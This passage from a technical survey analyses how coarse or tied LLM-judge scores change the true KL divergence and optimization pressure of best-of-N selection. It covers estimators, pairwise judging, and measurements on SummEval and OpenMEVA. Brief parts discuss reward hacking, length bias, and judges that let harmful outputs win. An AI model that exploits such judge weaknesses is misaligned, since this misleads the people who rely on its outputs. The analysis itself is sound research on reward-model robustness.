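If the judge is consistent, finer scores, repeated scoring and pairwise comparison each tend to move the divergence at a given N towards the value from the continuous-score formula. The three-level judge from the earlier examples gives 60% of responses its top score of 5. With 16 candidates and random tie-breaking, its divergence is 0.511 nats. If the judge starts using decimals and the old 5-point responses spread evenly over ten new scores, the share of responses with the top score falls from 60% to 6%. The divergence then rises to 1.797 nats,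 close to the formula's 1.835. If instead half of the old 5-point responses still share the highest score, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats, at any N.

If a finer score only splits the old levels, the old score is a function of the new one, so by the data-processing inequality the finer score cannot lower the divergence. This is not guaranteed if the new score also reorders responses across levels.

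### Decimal and expected scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared whole-number and decimal scores on a 0–5 scale in *RPC-Bench*, a benchmark of questions about research papers. For 300 questions, they took the three answers closest in length and had people judge which answer in each pair was more correct and complete.

| Judge | Pairwise AUC, whole numbers | Pairwise AUC, decimals | Spearman correlation, whole numbers | Spearman correlation, decimals |
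|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.923 | 0.914 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.709 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.918 |

The pairwise AUC measures how well a judge's preferences match people's on individual pairs. The Spearman correlation compares rankings after a statistical model has turned the pairwise results into overall scores. Decimal scores improved the AUC for all three judges and slightly lowered the Spearman correlation. The AUC, which modestly favors decimals, is more relevant to best-of-N selection because the task is to choose between individual answers. Neither measure shows how often scores tie, although Chen and colleagues report that whole-number scores clustered more.

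Before a language model judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score token. These probabilities are normally discarded, but an expected score uses them to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for one response, and 40%, 50% and 10% for another. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.1 and 3.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) formalizes this loss of information. In an example from *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026), the written score is 4 and the expected score is 3.842.

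*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely score produced more ties than any other method it tested, and that continuous methods were more accurate than discrete ones.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested expected scores on 60,829 pairs of responses. Their judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the overall score was the average of the four. The first two columns of results below are theirs. The last gives half credit for a tie, the average result of breaking ties at random.

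| Scoring method | Preferred response scores strictly higher | Tied | With half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 76.7% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Written score | 75.4% | 14.7% | 82.7% |
| Expected score, after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 79.2% |
| Written score, after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 79.4% |

Melikidze and colleagues cite the first column as evidence for expected scores, but that column counts every tie as a failure. With half credit for ties, the expected score falls from first place to last. If it had kept the order of every untied pair, it would have ranked only about one in eleven of the tied pairs correctly, far worse than chance. It must also have reversed many untied pairs, unless the two methods' figures are not comparable.

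Their other tests mostly favor the expected score, this time over the most likely score. Its average on RewardBench 2 was 0.744 against 0.698. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it agreed with people 62.7% of the time against 60.4%, though its Spearman correlation was slightly lower, at 0.67 against 0.70. The "Tie Rate" column in the RewardBench results, with values of 0.833 and 0.729, gives scores on a subtask called Ties, where higher is better. This subtask tests how the judge handles similar answers, not how often it ties.

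The ties returned when the judge reasoned before scoring. For 88.4% of prompts, it then put all its probability on a single score for every aspect of both responses. The software returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so any score outside that list counted as having zero probability. This cutoff may have caused some of the ties.

### Averaging several scorings

The average of m ratings on a scale with K levels can take up to m(K−1)+1 values. For example, five whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can have 46 different averages. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of repeated scoring, with a vote over several samples from a reward model that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10.

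Averaging repeated scores breaks ties only if the scores vary between runs. If a judge gives two responses an 8 on every run, their averages are also tied.

Landesberg had the judge score each of four candidates five times on 500 prompts. Using the average scores instead of single scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%, or 15 more correct selections out of 500. Breaking most of the ties therefore did little to improve selection.

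A version that uses fewer judge calls gets most of that gain. It scores each candidate once and stops if the leader is at least 10 points ahead on the 100-point scale. Otherwise it rescores only the top two, up to three scorings. In a simulation on the same data, this reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt, compared with 20 calls for full rescoring.

Repeating the same prompt may also miss the largest source of variation. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) reports that one team found reordering the criteria in the judge's instructions changed scores far more than rerunning the judge did. The team averaged scores from the original and reversed orders. Another team scored about twenty criteria separately and took a weighted combination of those scores, which produced final scores without ties.

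### When the same response gets different scores

If a judge's scores are fixed and ties are broken at random, the divergence over responses equals the score-level divergence. When the scores vary between runs, ties no longer determine the divergence over responses, which is at most the score-level divergence and can be much smaller.

Selection still multiplies the probability of each score s by a factor q_s/p_s. But a response no longer has a single score, so selection multiplies its probability by the average of this factor over all the scores the judge might give it. A response that could have scored 9 or 6 gets credit for both possibilities. This averaging pulls the factors closer to 1, and because x·log x is convex, it lowers the divergence. (The last step of Mroueh's proof, from scores to responses, covers this case and is then a strict inequality.) By the chain rule, the difference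 is

score-level divergence − divergence = Σ_y π_N(y)·L_y

where L_y is the KL divergence between the scores response y gets when it wins and the scores it gets in general. It measures how lucky the winners' scores were.

Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and a judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones, with the outcome varying at random from run to run. With 64 candidates, the winner has almost certainly passed, so the score-level divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. But 10% of winners are incorrect responses that the judge passed by chance. Selection has therefore raised the share of correct responses from 50% to 90%, and the true divergence is only 0.368 nats.

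If the judge scores every candidate five times, the winner has almost certainly passed all five, and more than 99.99% of winners are correct. The true divergence rises to 0.693 nats and the score-level divergence to 1.220. Averaging strengthens the selection in this case, but by less than one would infer from the scores alone.

The die-rolling judge mentioned earlier is the other extreme. The table shows what happens when it rolls once for each candidate and when it averages five rolls for each.

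| N | Top ties, one roll | Top ties, average of five | Winner's average of five | Score-level divergence, average of five (nats) | True divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 13% | 4.29 | 0.632 | 0 |
| 16 | 82% | 21% | 4.83 | 1.820 | 0 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 29% | 5.22 | 3.142 | 0 |

Averaging removes most of the top ties, but the selected response is still a random draw from the reference policy. The winner's score still rises with N, from 3.5 for a single response to 5.22 with 64 candidates, and the score-level divergence comes within 0.04 nats of the continuous-score formula.

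The rise in the winner's score is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that, on average, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between candidates. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this share the reliability. The die-rolling judge has a reliability of zero, so the winner's whole lead is luck.

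Reliability in this sense does not by itself determine the divergence. Errors that change from run to run average out, but a judge that always overrates long answers makes the same errors on every run, so selection shifts the policy towards long answers and the divergence rises.

The easiest way to remove ties is to add a tiny random number to every score. The score-level divergence then equals the continuous-score formula, but the policy is the same as with random tie-breaking, so the true divergence doesn't change.

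Larger random numbers weaken the selection itself. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, divide each score by a constant λ, add a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and select the highest total. Ties have probability zero for any λ. If the scores span a range Δ, the divergence is at most

min(log N, Δ²/(2λ²))

For scores from 3 to 5 and λ = 10, the bound is 0.02 nats, however many candidates the model writes. Liu and colleagues also show that soft best-of-N selection amounts to adding Gumbel noise to the scores.

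Real judges lie between these extremes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* argues that even small inconsistencies matter because the scores are so close together. An expected score avoids the random choice of a score token. If the judge writes no reasoning first and its computations are repeatable, each response again has a fixed score, and the divergence equals the score-level divergence.

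### Comparing responses head to head

A judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. If its preferences have no ties or cycles, they put the responses in a strict order, and the divergence is close to the value given by the continuous-score formula as long as no single response has a high probability.

Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and comparing the two directly. The comparison prompt allowed a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selections achieve.

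| Method | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs were controls that included a deliberately bad response. But both methods judged the same pairs, so the difference between them is informative. The most direct evidence comes from 3,662 pairs that tied when scored separately, even though their reference labels differed. GPT-5 picked a better response in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large.

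Landesberg concludes that much of the problem with separate scores comes from rounding, because the judge could tell the responses apart when asked to compare them. A simulation in the same paper suggests that the number of available scores explains only a little of the problem. With the noise held fixed, recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 levels and 40.8% for five. Going from 20 levels to a continuous scale gained less than three points, while direct comparison gained forty. Some of the difference probably arises because the judge gives many responses the same few scores. Seeing both responses at once may also help it notice things it misses when it reads them separately.

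The advantage is less certain with more than two candidates. In a full round robin, the judge compares every pair and the program selects the candidate with the most wins. This takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four candidates and 2,016 for 64. Ties also become possible again. For example, three of four candidates can tie if each beats the fourth and the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. If the judge flipped a coin for each comparison, two or more of four candidates would tie for the most wins half of the time.

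Landesberg ran full round robins with four candidates on small sets of prompts, and direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both judges.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, round robin | Tokens, separate scores | Tokens, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

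These samples are small, and GPT-5's 40 prompts may be unusual, because its separate scores recovered far more on them than the 21.0% they recovered on 5,000 prompts. On a larger set of 3,741 prompts, counting wins in the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% and cut the pairwise tie rate from 65.1% to 41.2%, but only 0.02% of the prompts had a complete round robin, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. The evidence for direct comparison is strong for two candidates and mixed for four.

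Studies that compare the two methods must also decide how to treat ties between separately scored responses. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which tests how well judges select among several responses, keeps all the tied responses and reports the worst, average and best result. If three of ten responses share the highest score and two of those three are correct, it records accuracies of 0, 2/3 and 1. The spread between the worst and best results shows how much accuracy a better way of breaking ties could add.

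### Ties broken by something other than quality

A team can also get finer scores by adding another feature of the response. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges against the reference labels, with and without response length as an extra input. Without length, one version of the recalibration, which can't reverse the order of two scores, lowered recovery by 0.3 points on average. With length, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but sign agreement (the share of pairs ranked correctly among those with different scores) fell by 3.7 points.

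If a selector already breaks ties at random, breaking them by something unrelated to quality doesn't change the expected quality, because it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Landesberg's explanation, that length doesn't track quality but raises recovery mechanically by breaking ties, therefore can't be right for such a selector. If the 2.6-point gain is real, length carried some information about quality, either among tied responses or by reordering others. The fall in sign agreement is compatible with this. Pairs that used to tie now count, and if length ranks them correctly 55% of the time, which is better than chance, they still lower an average that started between 60% and 78%.

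Breaking ties by length also adds to the true divergence, as the longest-response rule did. Small but repeatable differences in a reward model's decimals have the same effect. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses. It groups their scores into discrete clusters, based on how much the scores vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, training on the clustered scores led to less reward hacking and better policies than training on the original ones. When responses are equally good, a scorer that breaks the tie pushes the policy away from the reference without making the responses better.

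## Measuring the divergence from judge scores

The histogram formula needs only the share of responses that get each score on each prompt. A team can estimate those shares as follows:

1. Choose prompts that represent the ones the system will serve.
2. For each prompt, draw a pilot sample of responses from the reference policy and have the judge score all of them.
3. Turn each prompt's scores into a histogram and compute its divergence at the planned N.
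4. Average the divergences over prompts.

Suppose a pilot of 32 responses to one prompt contains two 10s, ten 9s and twenty 8s. The estimated probabilities of these scores are 0.0625, 0.3125 and 0.625. The histogram formula then gives a divergence of 0.503 nats at N = 4 and 1.544 nats at N = 16, while the continuous-score formula gives 0.636 and 1.835 nats. The same pilot works for every N, so a team can compare several values of N before choosing one.

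The result is valid only if the program breaks ties at random or by draw order. If the judge's scores vary between runs, the procedure estimates the score-level divergence, which is then an upper limit on the true divergence.

A team that runs best-of-N selection may already have its pilot data, because every selection produces N scored draws from the reference policy. The histogram has to include the losing candidates too. Logs from a program that stops at the first top score are unsuitable, because nearly every run ends with one, which makes top scores look more common than they are.

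### Why prompts need separate histograms

Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so a histogram that pools scores across prompts does not describe the actual selection, even though it needs far fewer samples per prompt.

Suppose the judge gives every answer to one prompt a 7 and every answer to another a 9. Selection changes nothing on either prompt, so the true divergence is zero. The pooled histogram has half its mass at 7 and half at 9. Computing the divergence from it treats the difference between prompts as a difference between responses, and gives 0.459 nats at N = 4, approaching log 2, or 0.693 nats, as N grows.

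Pooling can also make the divergence too small. Suppose the judge passes 90% of responses on half of the prompts and 10% on the other half. The limits for large N are −log 0.9 = 0.105 and −log 0.1 = 2.303 nats, which average 1.204. The pooled pass rate is 50%, so pooling gives a limit of 0.693. Because −log p is convex, averaging the pass rates before taking the logarithm gives a lower limit than averaging afterwards, unless the rates are equal.

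In this example, the direction of the error depends on N.

| N | Average of the per-prompt divergences (nats) | Divergence of the pooled histogram (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.161 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 0.761 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 1.198 | 0.693 |
| Limit | 1.204 | 0.693 |

Pooling gives nearly three times the true value at N = 4 but only a little over half of it at N = 64. Because the error changes sign, no fixed correction could make the pooled figure accurate.

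### Scores the pilot misses

A separate histogram for each prompt relies on a small sample. If 1% of responses to a prompt get a certain score, a pilot of 32 responses misses that score 72% of the time (0.99^32 = 0.725). This matters most when the missing score is the highest one, because best-of-64 selection would pick a response with that score 47% of the time.

When 1% of responses pass a test, the true divergence at N = 64 is 1.498 nats. If none of the 32 pilot responses passes, the histogram has a single level and the estimated divergence is zero. If one passes, the estimated pass rate is 1/32, about three times too high, and the estimated divergence is 2.627 nats. Averaged over all possible pilots, the estimated divergence is 0.72 nats, less than half the true value.

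Adding prompts of this kind reduces the random error in the average, but the average still settles at 0.72 instead of 1.498. Only a larger pilot for each prompt reduces the bias.

The estimate is much more accurate when the top score is common. If half of the responses pass, a pilot of 32 almost always includes both passes and failures, and the average estimate for large N is only about 0.016 nats too high. Judges that cluster their scores at the top of the scale are therefore the easiest to measure, because a pilot that contains the maximum score cannot have missed a higher one.

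### Counting subsets of the pilot

The histogram formula uses F_k^N as the probability that all N candidates score k or less. Estimating F_k from pilot frequencies amounts to drawing N responses from the pilot with replacement, so the same response can be drawn twice. This makes selection look weaker than it is with N fresh draws.

Schweisthal and colleagues avoid repeated draws by considering every possible set of N different responses from the pool. Each set is a fair sample of N candidates, so the average over all sets is an unbiased estimate of what best-of-N selection does. There is no need to list the sets. If the pilot has m responses, of which E score k or less and L score less than k, the estimated chance that the winner scores k is

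q_k ≈ [C(E, N) − C(L, N)]/C(m, N)

where C(E, N) is the number of ways to choose N responses from E. The numerator counts the sets whose highest score is k. For a pass/fail test, this gives the chance that at least one of N responses passes. Researchers who test models on programming problems estimate the same quantity, which they call pass@k, in this way, and Schweisthal and colleagues point out the connection.

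The pilot's two 10s, ten 9s and twenty 8s can form 35,960 sets of four. Of these, 4,845 contain only 8s, and 27,405 contain no 10. The estimated chances that the winner scores 10, 9 or 8 are therefore 23.8%, 62.7% and 13.5%. These give a divergence of 0.548 nats at N = 4, compared with 0.503 when drawing with replacement.

Schweisthal and colleagues designed the method for a different purpose, estimating the true reward of the selected responses when it is known for only one response per prompt. To do this, they also estimate the factor by which selection multiplies a given response's probability. They prove that this estimate is unbiased if there are at least N−1 other responses to compare with, and that it never exceeds N, however small the pool is.

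The divergence estimate is biased even when the factor is unbiased, because the divergence involves the factor's logarithm. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions, so if the estimates of the winner's score distribution and the reference distribution are both unbiased, the divergence computed from them is, on average, at least the true one. Subset counting therefore overestimates the divergence on average. Drawing with replacement has no such guarantee, and it underestimates the divergence for rare top scores.

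The next table shows the average result of both methods for the test that 1% of responses pass, at N = 64.

| Pilot size | Drawing with replacement (nats) | Counting subsets (nats) | True divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | not possible | 1.50 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| 256 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.50 |

Subset counting requires a pilot of at least N responses. This is a sensible minimum for the other method too, since a smaller pilot will often miss scores that the selection would find. With a pilot of 4N responses, both methods come within 10% of the true divergence in this rather hard case. Computing both takes little extra work, and a large difference between them suggests that the pilot is too small.

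### Drawing until the first top score

For large N, the divergence approaches −log p_top. Estimating p_top from a pilot and taking the logarithm has the same problem as before, and if the pilot contains no top score, the estimate is infinite.

Beirami and colleagues found an estimate that is exactly unbiased. Draw responses until one reaches the top score, and let M be the number of draws that takes. The estimate is the harmonic number

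H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

with H_0 = 0. If the first response gets the top score, the estimate is 0. If the second is the first to do so, it is 1, then 1.5 for the third and 1.83 for the fourth.

To see why this works, note that the term 1/j is part of the sum only if the first j draws all miss the top score, which has probability (1−p_top)^j. The average of the estimate is therefore

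Σ_j (1−p_top)^j/j = −log p_top

which is the standard power series for the logarithm. Beirami and colleagues prove the result for rewind-and-repeat, with any threshold score. With the highest reachable score as the threshold, it gives the limit for best-of-N selection under random tie-breaking.

A single estimate is very rough. With a top-score mass of 0.6, the true limit is 0.511 nats, but the estimate can only be 0, 1, 1.5 and so on. Still, its variance, Σ_j (1−p_top)^j/j², is at most π²/6, so the standard deviation stays below 1.29 nats however rare the top score is. With one estimate for each of 1,000 prompts, random error in the estimates adds at most about 0.04 nats to the standard error of the average. A team that wants only the average limit can therefore use one run per prompt, which takes 1/p_top draws on average.

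This also works with the logs that were unsuitable for a histogram. A program that stops at the first top score, or after N draws if there is none, records M whenever it finds a top score. For runs without one, the team can enter H_N, which makes the average somewhat too low. With N = 64, the average is 2.987 instead of 2.996 nats when 5% of responses get the top score, and 4.19 instead of 4.61 when 1% do.

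Like rewind-and-repeat, the estimate requires knowing the highest reachable score. If no response can reach the threshold, stopping after a fixed number of draws gives a value that depends only on that number. The estimate is also a poor guide to the divergence at moderate N when top scores are rare. For the test that 1% of responses pass, the limit is 4.605 nats, three times the divergence at N = 64.

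### Estimates from response probabilities

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator for the divergence at finite N. It uses the probability ε that the reference policy gives to the selected response, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. The estimate is d_N(ε), where

d_N(ε) = (1−ε)^N·[log N + (N−1)·log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N]·log([1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε)

This is the divergence for a policy whose best response has probability ε and whose other responses are all too rare to be drawn twice. It nearly matches the continuous-score formula when ε is much smaller than 1/N, and it is close to −log ε when ε is much larger than 1/N.

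The estimator works well when a model repeats itself, which is the problem it was designed for. In the Gemma 9B experiments, for prompts with short, predictable answers, it stayed close to the paper's best upper bound. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

The estimator assumes that distinct responses have distinct rewards, so it does not correct for ties between different responses. Suppose 60% of responses get the top score and N = 64. The true divergence under random tie-breaking is then 0.511 nats, whether or not those responses are identical. If they are all the single word "Paris", ε is 0.6 and the estimator correctly returns 0.511. If they are essays that the model would never write twice, ε is practically zero and the estimator returns 3.175.

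The paper also underestimates how many selections the estimate needs. It gives the number needed to bring the standard deviation of the average below δ as on the order of log N·log(1/δ). But averaging independent estimates reduces the standard deviation only with the square root of their number, so guaranteeing this takes on the order of (log N/δ)² selections.

The function d_N is still useful for tied scores if the top-score mass takes the place of ε. A corollary in the same paper says that the divergence is at most d_N of the best response's probability. Under random tie-breaking, the proof also works for score levels, and it gives

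divergence ≤ d_N(p_top)

This is the earlier lower bound on the formula's error, subtracted from the formula.

The bound can be computed from one number per prompt, the top-score mass p_top, instead of a whole histogram. An underestimate of p_top only loosens the bound, because d_N falls as p_top rises. If 20 of 32 pilot responses get a 5 on a 1–5 scale, a 95% lower confidence limit for p_top is about 0.46. The resulting bound is about 0.8 nats for any large N, which is low enough to rule out the formula's 3.175 nats at N = 64. An overestimate of p_top can put the bound below the true divergence. This can happen if a pilot's best score is 9 and the 9s are treated as the top level, but a few responses could earn a 10.

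### Measurements on summaries and stories

Choi and colleagues computed the divergence separately for each prompt on two sets of texts that several people had rated. The first, SummEval, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, 16 for each of 100 articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The second is part of OpenMEVA, a collection of machine-written stories, with 1,000 stories in each pool.

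Each calculation used one person's ratings of one quality as the judge's scores, giving 32 combinations of rater and quality for SummEval. It modeled drawing N candidates with replacement from the texts for one prompt and breaking ties at random. The results are exact for these pools.

Even without ties, a pool of 16 equally likely summaries limits the divergence to log 16, or 2.773 nats. The table includes the divergence for pools of 16 and 5 texts with no tied scores, to separate this effect from that of ties.

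| N | SummEval, average over articles | 16 texts, no ties | OpenMEVA, average over prompts | 5 texts, no ties | Continuous-score formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.191 | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.451 | 0.607 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.989 | 1.794 | 1.043 | 1.480 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 1.207 | 2.689 | 1.117 | 1.609 | 3.175 |

At N = 64, the formula gives a divergence more than two and a half times the measured value on both datasets. On SummEval, most of the difference comes from ties. The small pool lowers the divergence from 3.175 to 2.689 nats, and ties lower it by another 1.48 nats. At N = 2 and N = 4, the pool has almost no effect, so ties account for nearly all of the difference.

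On OpenMEVA, the small pool probably matters more than ties. The median divergence at N = 64 is 0.916 nats, which is log(5/2), the limit when two of five stories share the top rating. If there are five stories per prompt, the pool accounts for about 1.57 of the 2.06 nats between the formula and the measured value, and ties account for the other 0.49. SummEval's median of 1.386 nats is log 4, the limit when four of an article's 16 summaries share the top rating.

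The divergence varies widely around these averages. On 5.8% of SummEval prompts, it stays at or below 0.10 nats even at N = 64, which is possible only if at least 15 of the 16 summaries have the same rating. For six of the 32 combinations, all with expert raters, 78% to 89% of all summaries share the top rating, so selection has few lower-rated summaries to exclude.

The quality of the selected texts levels off too. On SummEval, selection raised the average rating by 0.361 points at N = 4, 0.476 at N = 16 and 0.497 at N = 64. From N = 16 to N = 64, the divergence given by the formula rises by 1.34 nats, while the measured divergence rises by 0.22 nats and the average rating by 0.02 points.

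Individual people gave these scores, not a language model, although a 1–5 scale with many ratings at the top is much like the judges described earlier. The candidates also came from different systems, so ties are probably rarer than among responses from one model.

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of the SummEval summaries, but only with all articles in one pool. The median divergence was 0.189 nats at N = 2 and 3.000 at N = 64, close to the formula's values. This is partly because each summary's score was an average of 3 to 12 separate scorings, which leaves few ties, and partly because the articles were pooled. With 16 summaries per article, the divergence from selecting within an article cannot exceed 2.689 nats at N = 64, so the pooled figure overstates the divergence of ordinary best-of-N selection.

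In the human ratings, that error varies unpredictably between datasets. At N = 64, pooling the OpenMEVA stories gives a median of 2.563 nats, more than twice the per-prompt average of 1.117. On SummEval, the pooled median is 1.266 nats and the per-prompt average is 1.207, so someone who checked only SummEval would have concluded that pooling does no harm.

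## When coarse scores overstate or understate optimization pressure

Developers describe the optimization pressure of best-of-N selection in at least five ways: by the number of candidates N, the continuous-score formula, the true divergence, the rise in the average judge score, or the largest factor by which selection multiplies any response's probability. If scores never tie, N determines all of these except the rise in score. When scores tie, the five measures can imply very different amounts of pressure. The table shows the two judges from the earlier examples, with ties broken at random.

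| Judge | N | Formula (nats) | True divergence (nats) | Rise in average score | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 6–10, 5% at the top | 4 | 0.636 | 0.549 | 0.86 | 3.7 |
| Scores 6–10, 5% at the top | 16 | 1.835 | 1.514 | 1.41 | 11.2 |
| Scores 6–10, 5% at the top | 64 | 3.175 | 2.769 | 1.81 | 19.2 |
| Scores 3–5, 60% at the top | 4 | 0.636 | 0.409 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Scores 3–5, 60% at the top | 16 | 1.835 | 0.511 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
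| Scores 3–5, 60% at the top | 64 | 3.175 | 0.511 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

With the three-level judge, going from 4 to 64 candidates multiplies the formula's value by five but raises the true divergence by only a quarter. The average score rises by 0.03 points, and the largest factor barely changes.

### The limit on amplification

Under random tie-breaking, selection favors the top-scoring responses most, so their factor is the largest:

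largest factor = (1 − (1−p_top)^N)/p_top

The numerator is a probability, so the factor can't exceed 1/p_top. It can't exceed N either, because the chance that at least one of N candidates gets the top score is at most N·p_top. Therefore

largest factor ≤ min(N, 1/p_top)

If 30% of responses get the top score, best-of-64 selection makes no response more than 3.3 times as likely as before. With continuous scores, the factor can reach 64. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed N for any judge, but with a coarse judge the limit is often much smaller, at 1/p_top, where p_top is the share of responses that get the top score. The smaller of these two limits is loosest when N is close to 1/p_top, and even there the largest actual factor is about 63% of it.

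The expression for the largest factor is also the expected number of draws for a program that stops at the first top score. On average, the number of times a given response appears is its probability multiplied by the expected number of draws. The program returns a top-scoring response as soon as it appears, so the chance of returning that response equals the average number of times it appears.

For rare flaws, this limit is a much stronger guarantee than the divergence. Suppose 1% of a model's recipes would make people ill. With p_top = 0.3 and random tie-breaking, best-of-64 selection returns one of these recipes at most 3.3% of the time, even if the judge gives all of them the top score. Without ties, or with a tie-breaking rule that favors the bad recipes, the figure can reach 47%.

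Sriraman and Block discuss a related measure, the chance that the selected response's probability grew by at least a factor of M. With continuous scores and 64 candidates, 97% of winners at least doubled in probability, but with the three-level judge none do, for any N. They also propose a version of best-of-N selection that penalizes growth beyond a factor of M, and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows. A coarse judge with random tie-breaking imposes a similar limit by accident, with M = 1/p_top.

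### How the formula distorts reward–divergence plots

Researchers often compare best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning by plotting reward against divergence. A trained model assigns a probability to every response, so they can estimate its divergence by averaging the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's over responses it writes. For best-of-N selection, they usually take the divergence from the formula. When the judge's scores tie, the formula overstates the divergence, so the best-of-N points appear too far to the right. This doesn't affect the reinforcement-learning points.

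An ideal reinforcement-learning run with a KL penalty ends at a policy that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. No other policy reaches the same average score with less divergence. With the three-level judge, best-of-4 selection reaches an average of 4.97 points at 0.409 nats, and the ideal policy needs the same divergence to within 0.001 nats. But the plot would show best-of-4 at 0.636 nats, so reinforcement learning would wrongly appear to need over a third less divergence to reach the same score.

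At N = 64 the error can reverse a comparison. A trained model that always earned 5 points at a divergence of 2 nats would appear to have moved less from the reference policy than best-of-64 selection, for which the formula gives 3.175 nats. It would actually have moved almost four times as far.

Published trade-off curves therefore give a conservative estimate of how much reward best-of-N selection gains per nat, as Beirami and colleagues point out. Correcting for ties could only widen the advantage that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N selection over reinforcement learning. However, the curves do not give a conservative estimate of how much optimization a judge can withstand.

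Suppose a team runs the three-level judge with 16 to 1,024 candidates, and human reviewers find that the quality of the selected responses stays the same. The true divergence is 0.511 nats throughout, so the team has tested nearly the same policy several times. But the formula gives a divergence that rises from 1.8 to 5.9 nats, which makes the judge appear reliable under heavy optimization.

Fitting a curve can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose true quality follows the form that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the true divergence, α = 1 and β = 0.3. Quality would peak at 2.8 nats, but the three-level judge can't reach that divergence, so quality levels off at 0.56. If a researcher takes the divergence from the formula and fits the same form to the results for N = 4, 16 and 64, the fit gives a peak at 1.9 nats and a quality of 0.25 at N = 1,024, where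 the actual quality is still 0.56.

Averaging over prompts makes a plateau harder to interpret. If the policy has stopped changing on 80% of prompts and accuracy falls by 10 points on the rest, the average falls by only 2 points. A team can check each prompt by computing 1 − (1−p_top)^N, the probability that at least one of the N candidates gets the top score. Where this is close to 1, sampling more candidates adds little optimization pressure.

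### Pressure that the scores miss

The average judge score can also make selection look weaker than it is. With the longest-response rule from the earlier example, the score stops rising after a few candidates, while the true divergence keeps growing with N. A divergence computed from score histograms does not reflect this growth either. The limit of 1/p_top no longer applies, so selection can multiply a response's probability by nearly N.

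*GRRM* (2026), which studies reward models for translation, uses the term score saturation for judges that frequently give the maximum score. In reinforcement learning that compares responses within a group, saturation shrinks the differences between their scores and erases the learning signal, so training stalls. Best-of-N selection must still return a response when scores tie, so a tie-breaking rule can keep changing the policy after the scores stop distinguishing between responses.

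Comparing winners with the losing candidates they tied with can reveal this hidden pressure. If ties are broken at random, the two groups should be alike on average in length, likelihood and every other property. If the winners are consistently longer, the program is selecting for length.

Replacing a coarse judge with a finer one also raises the pressure without changing N. When the three-level judge in the earlier example switched to decimals, the divergence at N = 16 rose from 0.511 to 1.797 nats, and the largest factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability rose from 1.7 to 10.5. Three or four candidates with decimal scores give about as much divergence as sixteen with three-level scores.

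A team that tested N = 16 with the old judge therefore can't assume that N = 16 is safe with the new one. If quality drops after the switch, the new judge may look worse only because the old one was never under much optimization pressure.

### Equal divergence, different quality

A coarse judge keeps the divergence low, which gives some protection against rare flaws, as the recipe example shows, but not against common ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and a judge gives the top score to 60% of all answers. If the top-scoring answers are exactly the correct ones, selection with many candidates raises accuracy to 100%. If they are instead all the incorrect answers and a third of the correct ones, accuracy falls to 33%. The divergence is 0.511 nats in both cases.

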